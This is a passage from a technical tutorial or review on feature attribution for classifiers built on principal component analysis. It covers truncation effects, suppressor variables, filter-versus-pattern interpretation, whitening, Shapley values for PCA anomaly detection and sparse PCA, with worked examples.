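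In *Latent SHAP*, Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) directly tested the signed version of the rule in the opposite direction, from features to principal components. They trained a logistic regression on eight correlated features, computed SHAP values for the features, and passed those values through the PCA transformation to get attributions for the components. Since PCA kept every component, they could also invert it and run Kernel SHAP on the components to get reference values. Measured by cosine similarity to these, the shortcut showed "very poor performance". This was a simple problem, with a linear true boundary between the classes and a model that reached 98.2% accuracy.

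### The case for whole bands

Zhang and colleagues argue that explanations of spectra should focus on bands instead of single wavelengths. Neighbouring wavelengths carry much the same signal, so the exact wavelength a model uses has little chemical meaning. Other researchers have grouped neighbouring wavelengths into zones before running SHAP or LIME. Zhang and colleagues object that a substance such as fat can leave signals in several separate parts of the spectrum, and grouping by zone would treat these signals as unrelated. PCA can group wavelengths that vary together even when they are far apart.

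This is a good reason to report results by band, but it doesn't justify splitting a component's score among wavelengths according to its loadings. An analyst can instead add up exact attributions over all the wavelengths in a band, or over several separate regions that belong to the same substance. The total would be small or negative where the spectrum itself provided little support. A SHAPCA map is still useful if the reader reads it as a picture of the regions that the important components cover.

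### Retro-projection in preference learning

Some methods use loadings only to choose which features to name. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict which of two recipes a person would prefer. They used ILASP, a logic-based learning system, to approximate each network with short rules such as "prefer recipes with more vegetables". ILASP slows sharply as the number of features grows, so they used PCA in two ways to reduce it.

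In the indirect version, the researchers keep only the original features with large loadings and learn rules about those. A feature qualifies if its absolute loading in one of the leading components is at least two standard deviations above that component's average, a threshold that selects about 5% of the features in each component. In the direct version, ILASP learns rules about the components themselves, and the researchers then replace each component with its qualifying features, a step they call retro-projection.

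Their rules agreed with the networks on about 70% of recipe pairs. Direct PCA generally gave better agreement and ran much faster. However, its rules did worse against the users' stated preferences. Fossemò and colleagues suggest that the rules on components were too simple and too closely fitted to the training pairs.

For the direct version, the agreement figure applies to rules about whole components, before retro-projection removes most of the features, so the shortened explanation may be much less accurate. In the earlier example of a component with 400 loadings, the threshold would select only the ten largest, which is the naming shortcut that Cadima and Jolliffe warned against. The indirect version avoids this problem because its rules use the original features from the start.

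### Latent SHAP

Bitton and colleagues developed Latent SHAP for models whose inputs are hard to interpret but can be turned into more meaningful features. For example, a program can detect a smile from an image's pixels, but a list of facial attributes isn't enough to reconstruct the exact pixels. Ordinary SHAP would need to turn the attributes back into pixels, because it changes the meaningful features and then runs the model on matching inputs.

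Latent SHAP estimates the model's output instead. It creates many variations of the original input, runs the model on them, and converts each one into the meaningful features. To estimate the output for a new combination of features, it averages the known outputs, giving more weight to those from similar combinations. It then fits the usual Kernel SHAP regression.

In the PCA test, the method's average cosine similarity to the reference values was 0.93 with 200 background cases. When Bitton and colleagues added a little noise to the components, similarity stayed between 0.78 and 0.90 with more than 100 background cases. *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (Malach, Meiseles and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method's faithfulness on a second controlled dataset, dSprites, and applied the method to language and cybersecurity models.

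The estimates depend on having enough similar examples. One test used a model that rated the attractiveness of celebrities' faces. For one face, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important attribute when the estimate used 50 background cases, but it fell out of the top nine with 150.

A classifier trained on principal components doesn't need this approximation, because SHAP can run on the composed model. Latent SHAP would be more useful for a model trained directly on raw spectra if a doctor wanted an explanation in terms of estimated fat, water and haemoglobin levels. Software can estimate those levels from a spectrum, but many different spectra could give the same estimates.

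## What dropping components does to attributions

An attribution method run on the composed model g gives correct results for g even if PCA has dropped most of the components. But g can't respond to the dropped components, whatever the classifier learns from the kept ones, and this limits every later explanation.

### Gradients confined to the kept loadings

When PCA keeps r components, W has r columns, and by the chain rule the gradient of g is a weighted sum of those columns:

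∇g(x) = w_1 · ∂f/∂z_1 + … + w_r · ∂f/∂z_r

Here w_k is the column of loadings for component k. The classifier determines the weights in this sum, but the columns come from PCA, which doesn't use the labels. With 400 wavelengths and ten components, the gradient always lies in the same ten-dimensional subspace of the 400-dimensional input space.

Two features with equal loadings in every kept component therefore have equal gradients. If PCA keeps only z1 in the running example, x1 and x2 both have a loading of 0.71, so their gradients are equal for every classifier and every case. (If the analyst standardised the features first, this applies to the standardised values.) Integrated Gradients can still give the two features different attributions, but only if they lie at different distances from their baselines. If the distances are equal, the Shapley values are also equal, because swapping the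 two features doesn't change the model's output.

For images, each gradient map is a combination of the loading patterns of the components that were kept. Nguyen and colleagues warn that PCA may remove the fine detail these maps need.

Because of the same restriction, moving the input along a dropped direction doesn't change the output. With only z1, the inputs (3, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all get the same score, because x1 + x2 is 4 in each. If a disease raised the signal at one wavelength and lowered it at another, exactly along a dropped direction, the model would give the same output with and without the disease.

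### A label that depends on one feature

Suppose PCA keeps only z1 and the label is exactly x1. The best linear prediction from z1 is then

g(x) = z1/√2 = (x1 + x2)/2

The prediction's variance is 0.8 and the label's is 1, so R² is 0.8. At x = (3, 1), the prediction is 2 and the label is 3. Relative to the baseline (0, 0), the attributions are 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2.

The 0.5 correctly describes the model, since setting x2 to its average would lower the prediction from 2 to 1.5, but it is misleading about the data, because x1 is enough to predict the label. The model uses x2 only because truncation left it only the sum of the two features. If PCA had kept z2, the best prediction would be x1, and the attributions would be 3 and 0.

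If the label were x2 instead, the best prediction from z1 would again be (x1 + x2)/2. Both labels lead to the same model, so no attribution method applied to that model could show which feature the label depends on.

More generally, suppose the label is a weighted sum of the original features with weights β. Least-squares regression on the kept components replaces these weights with

β_kept = W Wᵀ β

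which is the part of β that lies in the span of the kept loadings. In the example, a label a·x1 + b·x2 gives both features the weight (a + b)/2.

Dropping a component can change the weights substantially while barely reducing accuracy. If the correlation between x1 and x2 were 0.98 instead of 0.6, z1 would hold 99% of the variance and predict the label, which equals x1, with an R² of 0.99. The model's weights on x1 and x2 would still be 0.5 and 0.5, instead of the 1 and 0 it would have with both components.

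*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) describes a similar effect in linear classifiers. The less a component varies, the larger the weight it needs to have the same influence, so a component with a hundredth of another's variance needs ten times the weight. The paper's classifiers gave large weights to many low-variance components, and dropping those components forced their weights to zero but reduced accuracy only slightly. The paper recommends this as a defence against adversarial attacks, but it also means that dropping components can remove the largest parts of a model's gradient without much effect on its test results.

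### A label that depends on a difference

If the label is x1 − x2, then a = 1 and b = −1, so both weights become zero. This label equals √2·z2, and PCA has dropped z2. The kept component holds 80% of the variance, but the best linear model on it predicts 0 for every case and gives both features an attribution of 0, even for the case (3, 1), whose label is 2.

For jointly normal data, a nonlinear classifier would do no better, because z1 and z2 are independent. In *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis*, Tembine (2026) proves more generally that if the label depends only on dropped components, the kept ones carry no information about it, and the best possible classifier gives the same answer for every input. This happens in one of Tembine's examples even though PCA keeps more than 99.9999% of the variance.

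The proof assumes independent components, which PCA doesn't guarantee. If z1 determined z2, for instance, dropping z2 would lose nothing.

Overall accuracy can hide the failure when one class is rare. In the ULB fraud data, a model that called every transaction legitimate would be right 99.8% of the time. A flexible classifier may also fit chance patterns in the training data, and its attributions would then be non-zero and complete but contain no information about fraud. It is worth checking how well a model detects the rare class in new data before interpreting its attributions.

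### Low-variance components in real data

Statisticians were arguing about dropping components long before attribution methods existed. By the early 1980s, several textbooks and papers recommended dropping low-variance components from regressions, one textbook on the grounds that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) gave four counterexamples.

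One of them closely resembles the label x1 − x2. Airports need to predict the height of the cloud base, which depends on humidity. A simple measure of humidity is the difference between surface temperature and dewpoint, the temperature at which the air would be saturated. Temperature and dewpoint usually rise and fall together, so their difference varies little. Jolliffe ran a PCA on these two variables and the sea-surface temperature, using data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73. The last component was approximately temperature minus dewpoint. It accounted for 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

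If an analyst dropped that component, every model trained on the other two would have nearly equal gradients for temperature and dewpoint because of the span constraint. An explanation would then show an extra degree of either having about the same effect, even though warmer air raises the cloud base and a higher dewpoint lowers it.

The other three examples came from published studies. One study predicted the start of the monsoon from ten weather variables, and the component with the least variance was the third most important predictor. In another, from chemical engineering, a component that accounted for 0.06% of the variance belonged in the regression.

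Xie, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Characterization of Low-Correlation Signals in AI-Generated Image Detection*, compared 10,000 real faces with 10,000 generated ones. They measured each image's fractal dimension, which describes how rough its texture is, and compared the two groups with a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The statistic was 0.54 for the original images, 0.94 after they removed the top 24 components, and 0.99 after they removed the top 32. The leading components mostly describe the face itself, which generators reproduce well. However, the real and generated images came from different collections, so differences in image processing may explain part of the result.

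*Antidepressant Treatment Response Prediction With Early Assessment of Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* reports that a support vector machine did worst on the components that made up 95% of the variance and best on what remained after dropping the components that made up 99%. The paper attributes this to the leading components mostly capturing differences between people that were unrelated to their response to treatment. *White Light Transmission Spectroscopy for Rapid Quality Control Imperfection Identification* found a milder version of this in spectra, where the first component held most of the variance but only the second separated the classes.

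### Many weak components and a few strong ones

In image recognition, the evidence is more mixed. Balestriero and LeCun (*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, 2024) trained networks on images from TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs, projected onto different components. A network trained on the top components, with 90% of the pixel variance, reached 45% accuracy, while one trained on the bottom components, with only 20% of the variance, reached 55%.

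The bottom group had far more components, though. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, point out that the low-variance group must include nearly all the components to hold a comparable share of the variance. In CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, five of the 3,072 components hold 90% of the variance. When Ramesh and colleagues compared groups with equal numbers of components, the leading group predicted the labels best, but the last group still gave 20% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

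They also found that a component can contain information that a model doesn't use. Networks trained on complete images fell to chance when the test images lacked the leading components, although other networks could learn to classify from the remaining components. Attributions for the networks trained on complete images describe their reliance on the leading components, so small attributions to the remaining components don't mean that those components are uninformative.

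Handwriting shows the opposite pattern from TinyImagenet. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, ran a similar comparison on six datasets in five languages. Models read the text almost as well from a small set of leading components as from the full images, but could read almost none of it from low-variance components with the same total variance. Most of the variance in a line of handwriting comes from the ink strokes, which the model has to read. Balestriero and LeCun likewise found that images without backgrounds were an exception to their result.

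An analyst therefore can't use a variance threshold to judge how much label information PCA has kept. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), keeping 95% of the variance reduced the 512 internal features of three image classifiers to 14 to 16 components, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.03 percentage points. At the same threshold, tree ensembles in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) used 43 components instead of 245 features, and their F1 scores fell by two to three points. Dropping components may not be the only cause, since trees split on one input at a time and rotation alone can make their task harder. Training them on all 245 components would separate the two effects.

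### Why reversing the projection does not help

After truncation, many inputs share the same component values. A z1 of 2.83, for example, could come from (3, 1), (2, 2), (0, 4) or any other point where x1 + x2 = 4. With 400 wavelengths and ten components, the spectra that match a given set of component values fill a 390-dimensional space, although physical limits such as non-negative intensities rule some of them out.

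The usual reconstruction, Wz + mean, uses the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for an inverse when none exists. In the example, it picks (2, 2), the candidate closest to the mean. This is a reasonable guess, and for jointly normal data it is the average of all cases with the same z1. But it sets every dropped component to zero. Reconstructed cases in the example therefore always have x1 = x2, so they are no better than z1 for predicting a label that depends on x1 − x2.

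Explaining the reconstruction instead of the original case also changes the attributions. For the model (x1 + x2)/2, the cases (3, 1) and (2, 2) have the same prediction, but their attributions are 1.5 and 0.5 for the first and 1 and 1 for the second. An analyst who has the original case should use it. A lender that has W and an applicant's component scores, but not the original features, can't tell which of the two explanations is right.

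A small reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that the remaining components predict the label well. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, notes that the average squared error equals the variance of the dropped components. In the example, this error is 0.4 whatever the label is. But the R² from predicting the label with z1 alone is 1 if the label is x1 + x2, 0.8 if it is x1, and 0 if it is x1 − x2.

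### Adding components back

The most direct check is to retrain the classifier with more and more components and measure its performance on new data each time. An example in scikit-learn's documentation, *Principal Component Regression vs Partial Least Squares Regression*, has two correlated features and a target that follows the second component. R² is −0.026 with one component, slightly worse than always predicting the average, and 0.673 with two.

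Stopping at the first component that brings no improvement risks dropping useful components that come later. In the radio signals studied in *Through-Wall Detection using Software-Defined Radio based on adaptive Principal Component Analysis* (2026), a person's movement was clear in components 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8 but obscure in 3 and 5. It also helps to compare the results with those of a model trained on the original features. In *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025), accuracy rose quickly over the first ten components and then slowly, but never exceeded the accuracy with the unprocessed features.

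The analyst should also compute attributions for the same cases at each step, using the same baseline. In the running example with the label x1, adding z2 raises R² from 0.8 to 1 and changes the attributions from (1.5, 0.5) to (3, 0). With a correlation of 0.98, R² would rise by only 0.01, but the attributions would change just as much, so an analyst who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. Retraining a classifier normally changes the attributions somewhat, and the analyst can measure how much by repeating each step with different random seeds.

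A quicker test, which needs no new classifier, is to try to predict the model's errors on new cases from the dropped components. If these components predict the errors well, the model is missing information that PCA removed. For the label x1, the error is x1 − (x1 + x2)/2 = z2/√2, so z2 predicts it perfectly. The attributions could still be misleading even if the dropped components predict the errors poorly, because the errors may be too small to distinguish from noise when features are strongly correlated.

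## Correlated inputs: when an exact attribution still misleads

Analysts use PCA because their features are correlated. The composed model g gives exact attributions to those features, but correlation complicates attribution with or without PCA. It made explanations of raw spectra change from one training run to the next, and it can cause an exact method to assign most of the credit for a prediction to a feature unrelated to the label.

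### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus background noise, and a second sensor picks up only the noise. A model can improve its predictions by subtracting part of the second reading from the first. The second reading is a suppressor variable, an input that carries no information about the label but helps the model cancel noise in another input.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse the simplest case. The label y is 1 or −1 equally often, and the two features are

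x1 = y + n1

x2 = n2

Here n1 and n2 are normally distributed noise with correlation c and standard deviations s1 and s2. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights proportional to 1 and −c·s1/s2. If the correlation is 0.8 and both variances are 1, its score is

g(x) = x1 − 0.8·x2

and the sign of the score gives the predicted class. Subtracting 0.8·x2 reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.36, so accuracy rises from 84% with x1 alone to 95%. With x2 alone, accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

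For x = (1, 2), the score is −0.6, so the model predicts class −1. Relative to the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values both give 1 to x1 and −1.6 to x2. These values are exact, and they make sense: a reading of 2 on the second sensor suggests that noise added about 1.6 to the first, and subtracting that noise leaves −0.6. But x2 has the same distribution in both classes, and someone who sees it at the top of the list will probably conclude that high values of x2 are typical of class −1.

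Wilming and colleagues show that plain gradients, LIME and permutation importance also assign importance to x2. So do counterfactual explanations, because the smallest change that would alter the decision involves both features. Ablation tests don't reveal the problem either. Setting x2 to its average lowers accuracy from 95% to 84%, which would seem to confirm that x2 is important.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026). A disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model could use age to adjust the reading. Age would then appear in the explanation even though it is unrelated to the disease.

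### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, separate two things that people often read from the same list of weights. A filter is the set of weights a model uses to read out a signal. A pattern describes how that signal shows up in each feature. For a linear score with weights w, the pattern is, up to a constant factor,

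a = C w

where C is the covariance matrix of the features. Entry j is the covariance between feature j and the score.

In the suppressor example, x1 has a variance of 2 (1 from the label and 1 from the noise), x2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The pattern is therefore

a1 = 2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 1.36

a2 = 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = 0

So the filter is (1, −0.8), but the pattern is proportional to (1, 0). The two would be proportional if the features were uncorrelated and had equal variances.

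Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) explain in *Learning how to explain neural networks* why a linear model's weights, or filter, are a poor guide to the signal. In their two-feature example, a single source of noise moves both features, and the filter has to be perpendicular to that movement to cancel it. The filter's direction therefore depends on the noise, and changes if the noise affects the features in different proportions. Changing the proportions in which the signal affects the features changes only the filter's length and sign.

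A suppressor can have the largest weight. In one example from Haufe and colleagues, the best weights are proportional to (1, 2), although only the first feature differs between the classes. They also simulated 64 channels in an 8×8 grid, with a signal and a stronger source of noise that overlapped in one corner. Over 100 datasets, the filters of three logistic regressions had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true signal pattern. Converting the filters with the formula raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. The filters also had large weights in a corner that contained noise but no signal. These weights were very stable across the datasets, so neither retraining nor a significance test would have shown that they were misleading.

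The formula has since become a common tool in brain research. For example, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses it to interpret support vector machines trained on connections between brain regions.

A pattern's reliability depends on the quality of the model. Suppose a classifier uses only x1, with weights (1, 0). Its pattern is (2, 0.8), which gives x2 a nonzero value even though the classifier doesn't use x2 and x2 is unrelated to the label. This happens because the classifier's score still contains noise that x2 shares. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

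Nonlinear models have no single list of weights to convert. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) addresses this with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear approximation to the model around one case, as LIME does. It then produces a local pattern by regressing the features of training cases on the approximation's output, giving more weight to those near that case.

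On synthetic images with known answers, PatternLocal did much better than the other attribution methods on two nonlinear problems. On one of them, with correlated backgrounds, simple edge detectors did as well as PatternLocal or better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against the known answers, which an analyst with real data couldn't do.

### Why a full PCA does not remove the suppressor

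Principal components are uncorrelated, so it might seem that training on them would solve the problem. In the suppressor data, the components are

z1 = 0.87·x1 + 0.48·x2

z2 = 0.48·x1 − 0.87·x2

The best classifier gives them weights of 0.49 and 1.18. Multiplying these by the projection matrix W returns (1, −0.8), the same weights as before.

As with least-squares regression, a full PCA never changes the result of unregularised linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier. Its weights are C⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means. On the components, the covariance matrix becomes WᵀCW and the difference becomes Wᵀδ. The weights on the original features are then

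W (WᵀCW)⁻¹ Wᵀδ = C⁻¹δ

Unregularised logistic regression gives the same result, because a full PCA leaves the same linear boundaries available. Adding a penalty on the squared length of the weights doesn't change this unless the analyst rescales the components, because a rotation preserves length.

PCA makes the pattern easy to compute. For a single component, the loadings are both filter and pattern, because C only stretches an eigenvector. For a classifier with component weights v, the filter is Wv and the pattern is WΛv, where the diagonal matrix Λ multiplies each component's weight by that component's variance. In the example, the variances are 2.44 and 0.56, so the weights become 1.19 and 0.66, and the pattern is again (1.36, 0). *Envelope reconstruction of speech and music highlights stronger tracking of speech* uses a similar method on electrical recordings from the scalp. It converts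 a decoder's weights into a forward model in component space, then converts that model back to the electrodes.

Dropping z2 would reduce accuracy to 75%, lower than with x1 alone. Both loadings of z1 are positive, so the classifier would have to add the second sensor's noise instead of subtracting it.

### Whitening and the original axes

Whitening transforms data so that the outputs are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. There are infinitely many ways to do this, because rotating whitened data leaves it white.

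PCA whitening divides each component by its standard deviation. In the running example, with its correlation of 0.6, the outputs are

0.56·x1 + 0.56·x2

1.12·x1 − 1.12·x2

The first output has a correlation of 0.89 with both features, so neither feature has a better claim to it.

Other methods add a step that multiplies the rescaled components by W, which rotates them back towards the original axes:

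u = W Λ^(−1/2) Wᵀ (x − mean)

The outputs are then 1.19·x1 − 0.40·x2 and 1.19·x2 − 0.40·x1. Each has a correlation of 0.95 with its own feature and 0.32 with the other. For an image, this gives one output per pixel, so an attribution map can still be drawn on the original grid, but each output is a mixture of pixels.

Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested whether such transforms lead to better explanations. They generated 8×8 images in which four-pixel shapes determined the class, so they knew which pixels an explanation should highlight. They used one linear and three nonlinear classification problems. In some images, the background pixels varied independently. In others, smoothing correlated neighbouring pixels, which turned background pixels into suppressors.

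They trained three kinds of model, from logistic regression to a convolutional network, and explained them with 16 attribution methods. For the smoothed images, they also trained models after each of five transforms:

- Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation all rotate back to the original axes. They differ mainly in the matrix they start from, such as the covariance matrix or the correlation matrix.
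- Cholesky whitening goes through the pixels in order and removes from each one what the earlier pixels predict.
- Partial regression replaces each pixel with the part that all the other pixels can't predict. The outputs may still be correlated, so strictly speaking this isn't whitening.

Clark and colleagues measured how many of the highest-ranked pixels belonged to the shapes and how far the highlighted areas were from the shapes. Smoothing the background worsened the explanations on both measures. The three methods that rotate back restored average results nearly to the level of the unsmoothed images. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less, and the benefits varied across attribution methods.

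They then applied the transforms to the two-feature suppressor problem. By their calculations, only partial regression gives the second output a weight of zero in the best classifier. Sphering, for instance, shrinks the second weight from −0.8 times the first to −0.37 times.

Partial regression works here because its first output is x1 − 0.8·x2, which is already the best score. That output is labeled x1 but includes the suppressor, x2. All of the transforms are invertible, so after any of them the weights on the original features are still (1, −0.8). Clark and colleagues note that the result doesn't extend beyond two features. With more, each residual depends on all the other features, so the outputs for background pixels may still contain some of the signal.

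Cholesky whitening should also work in two dimensions if it processes x2 first, because its second output is then proportional to x1 − 0.8·x2. Clark and colleagues report a non-zero weight for this order too, but they appear to have swapped the features in their formula without swapping the class means. With both swapped, the weight on x2's output is zero.

Whitening can make an attribution map look cleaner, but the map then attributes a new model's output to transformed pixels. A doctor asking about a measured wavelength would still need attributions for the composed model, which includes both the whitening step and the new model.

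### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Interventional and conditional Shapley values both give credit to the suppressor, but in different amounts. At x = (1, 2), the interventional values are 1 and −1.6.

To compute the conditional values, first suppose that only x2 = 2 is known. The expected value of x1 is then 1.6, so the expected score is 1.6 − 1.6 = 0, the same as the average score. This is reasonable, since x2 alone carries no information about the label. If only x1 = 1 is known, the expected value of x2 is 0.19 and the expected score is 0.85. Adding x2 then lowers the score to −0.6. Averaging over both orders gives 0.12 for x1 and −0.72 for x2, so the suppressor still gets most of the attribution.

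Janzing and colleagues object that the conditional rule credits features the model doesn't use, and that objection applies here too. For the classifier that uses only x1, the score at (1, 2) is 1. Knowing x2 alone raises the expected score from 0 to 1.6, because x2 helps predict x1. The conditional values are then 0.2 for x1 and 0.8 for x2, so x2 gets four times as much credit as the only feature in the model, although x2 doesn't predict the label.

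The interventional rule can run the model on unrealistic inputs, and this problem gets worse as correlation increases. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.98, and an analyst explains the case (2, 2) using the background case (−2, −2). Both cases are plausible, but the method also runs the model on (2, −2), where z2 is 2.83. That is 20 standard deviations from its mean and far outside the training data.

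Dropping low-variance components can reduce this problem. If PCA keeps only z1, the classifier receives 0 for the mixed case, which is an ordinary value. But a spectrum assembled from two patients could still produce an unusual combination of the components that PCA kept.

Conditional values avoid most of these implausible inputs, but they require an estimate of how the absent features are distributed given the known ones. That distribution is hard to estimate with hundreds of wavelengths and a few hundred patients. PCA can supply a simplified model of the covariance, which makes the estimation easier.

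### Shapley values for PCA anomaly scores

PCA can also detect anomalies without a classifier. An analyst fits it to normal data, keeps a few components, and reconstructs each new case from them. The anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences between the features and their reconstructions. Takeishi (2019) points out in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* that a faulty value in one feature can cause a large difference in another, so the feature with the largest difference may not be the faulty one.

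In the running example with only z1 kept, the reconstruction of (3, 1) is (2, 2). Both features have a squared error of 1, so the errors don't show which feature is unusual. With two standardised features and one component, the two errors are equal in every case.

Takeishi instead computes conditional Shapley values for the total error, using probabilistic PCA. This version of PCA assumes that the data are normally distributed and that their covariance matrix has the form

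C = LLᵀ + σ²I

Here L has one column per kept component, and σ² is a noise variance that all features share. Given the known features x_S, measured from their means, the absent ones have the expected values

m = C_rest,S · C_S⁻¹ · x_S

where C_S holds the covariances among the known features and C_rest,S holds those between absent and known features. A similar formula gives the covariance matrix of the absent features. The anomaly score is quadratic, so its expected value depends only on these two quantities, and Takeishi can calculate v(S) exactly under the model. The Shapley sum still has too many terms, so the method samples random orders of features.

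For two features the sum is short enough to work out by hand. At (3, 1) the total error is 2, and the average error in the data is 0.4, which leaves 1.6 to divide:

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction errors | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1.12 | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 2.8 | −1.2 | 1.6 |

Both kinds of Shapley value are larger for x1, which is further from its mean. But the interventional rule pairs x1 = 3 with values of x2 drawn independently of x1, which breaks the correlation that the detector monitors. These artificial pairs have an average error of 5, so the actual x2 seems to reduce the anomaly. Takeishi similarly argues for conditional values because PCA is a useful detector only when the features depend on each other.

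Takeishi tested the method on data about 387 cars with 11 features, such as price, weight and engine size. In each of 957 trials, he replaced one feature of one car with the highest value in the test set. The altered feature had the largest reconstruction error in 31.6% of trials and the largest Shapley value in 48.4%. It ranked among the top three by reconstruction error in 60.5% of trials and by Shapley value in 80.1%. A perfect result was impossible because some cars already had the highest value. When he used the lowest values instead, the altered feature ranked first by reconstruction error in 27.1% of trials and by Shapley value in 48.4%.

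The advantage over reconstruction errors may be small on other data. On ten public anomaly datasets, the typical correlation between a feature's reconstruction error and its Shapley value ranged from 0.76 to 0.98. Takeishi didn't compare the method with interventional SHAP, so we can't tell from the tests how much of the gain came from the conditional rule.

### Should an attribution describe the model or the data?

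The case for describing the model is that someone has to know what the deployed system will do. In the suppressor example, suppose the second sensor fails and reports 0 instead of 2. The score changes from −0.6 to 1, which changes the predicted class. An engineer would learn about this dependence from the attribution of −1.6 but not from the pattern, which gives x2 a value of zero.

Patterns can also contain very little information about the model. Haufe and colleagues note that for ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern equals the covariance of each feature with the label, which anyone could calculate without training a model. Gjølbye and colleagues have the same concern about their own method, so they use the approximation's output instead of the true label because using the label "would explain the task, not the model".

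Pattern-based attributions for single cases can be confusing too. For a linear model, Kindermans and colleagues multiply each weight by the signal estimated from the pattern. At (1, 2), this attributes the whole score of −0.6 to x1 and nothing to x2. But x1 is above its average and has a positive weight, so the negative score can't be explained without x2.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that describing the model isn't enough for most purposes people have in mind, such as finding faults in the data, making discoveries or choosing what to change. For these purposes, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues propose as a minimum requirement that a method mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically related to the label. They call this the statistical association property. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and both kinds of SHAP value fail this requirement.

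Taken literally, the requirement is too strict when features interact. Suppose two independent features are each 1 or −1 equally often, and the label is their product. Neither feature alone is related to the label, but together they determine it. A method that met the requirement would have to give both features zero attribution.

The argument is more persuasive for discrimination audits. Suppose x2 in the suppressor example is a protected attribute, such as age. An auditor who sees its weight of −0.8 might tell the company to remove x2. But the score x1 − 0.8·x2 is statistically independent of x2, because the subtraction removes the noise that x1 shares with x2. If the company used x1 alone, the score would have a 0.57 correlation with x2. To judge the effect of removing x2, the auditor needs the covariance matrix as well as the weights.

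Kindermans and colleagues treat explaining a model's function and explaining the signal it detects as separate but complementary tasks. Both explanations are easy to report for a linear pipeline with PCA, where Wv gives the weights on the original features and WΛv gives the pattern.

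## Reducing dimensions while keeping features identifiable

The composed model gives every original feature an attribution, but for a spectrum this means hundreds of attributions, many of them small and nearly interchangeable. Analysts who want a shorter list can reduce the dimensions so that each one depends on only a few named features. They then have to trade off the share of variance kept, the accuracy of the predictions, and the number of original features in each dimension.

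In the running example, z1 keeps 80% of the variance but combines two features. x1 alone accounts for 68%, because it explains all of its own variance and 36% of x2's. For two standardised features with a positive correlation r, the first component keeps (1 + r)/2 of the variance and a single feature accounts for (1 + r²)/2. The gap is largest at r = 0.5, where it is 12.5 percentage points. At r = 0.98 it is about 1 point, so keeping one of two nearly identical features loses little variance.

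The effect on accuracy depends on the label. With r = 0.6, the best linear predictions have these R² values:

| Label | Using z1 | Using x1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| x1 + x2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| x1 − x2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Although x1 keeps less variance than z1, it predicts two of the four labels better.

### Sparse and rotated components

Sparse PCA looks for components that use only a few features each. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2006), in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, start by rewriting PCA as a regression problem. For centred cases x_i, their method minimises

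Σ_i ‖x_i − A Bᵀ x_i‖² + λ Σ_k ‖b_k‖² + Σ_k μ_k ‖b_k‖₁, subject to AᵀA = I

Here Bᵀ turns a case into a few components, and A rebuilds the case from them. The first term is the reconstruction error. The λ term makes the solution well defined when there are more features than cases. The last term penalizes the sum of the absolute weights in each column b_k of B, which pushes small weights to exactly zero. A larger μ_k gives a sparser component. Without the last term, the columns of B, scaled to length 1, are the ordinary PCA loadings.

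The algorithm starts from ordinary PCA. It holds A fixed and finds each column of B with a penalised regression, then holds B fixed and updates A. It repeats these two steps until the weights stop changing.

Zou and colleagues tested the method on a classic dataset of 180 pit props (timbers that support mine tunnels), with 13 measurements of each. They compared it with SCoTLASS, an earlier sparse method, and with simple thresholding, which sets the smallest loadings to zero. For six components, the results were:

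| Method | Variance explained | Non-zero loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 86.9% | 78 |
| Sparse PCA | 75.8% | 18 |
| Simple thresholding | 71.9% | 18 |
| SCoTLASS | 69.3% | 47 |

Sparse PCA reduced the average number of features per component from 13 to three, but explained 11 percentage points less variance. Three of the six components each consist of a single measurement, so they need no interpretation.

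The sparse components also become correlated, so their variances partly overlap. Adding up the variances of all six would give 80.5% of the total variance. Zou and colleagues instead count only the part of each component that the earlier ones can't predict, which gives 75.8%. Because of the correlation, interventional and conditional Shapley values for the components can also differ, even if the data are jointly normal.

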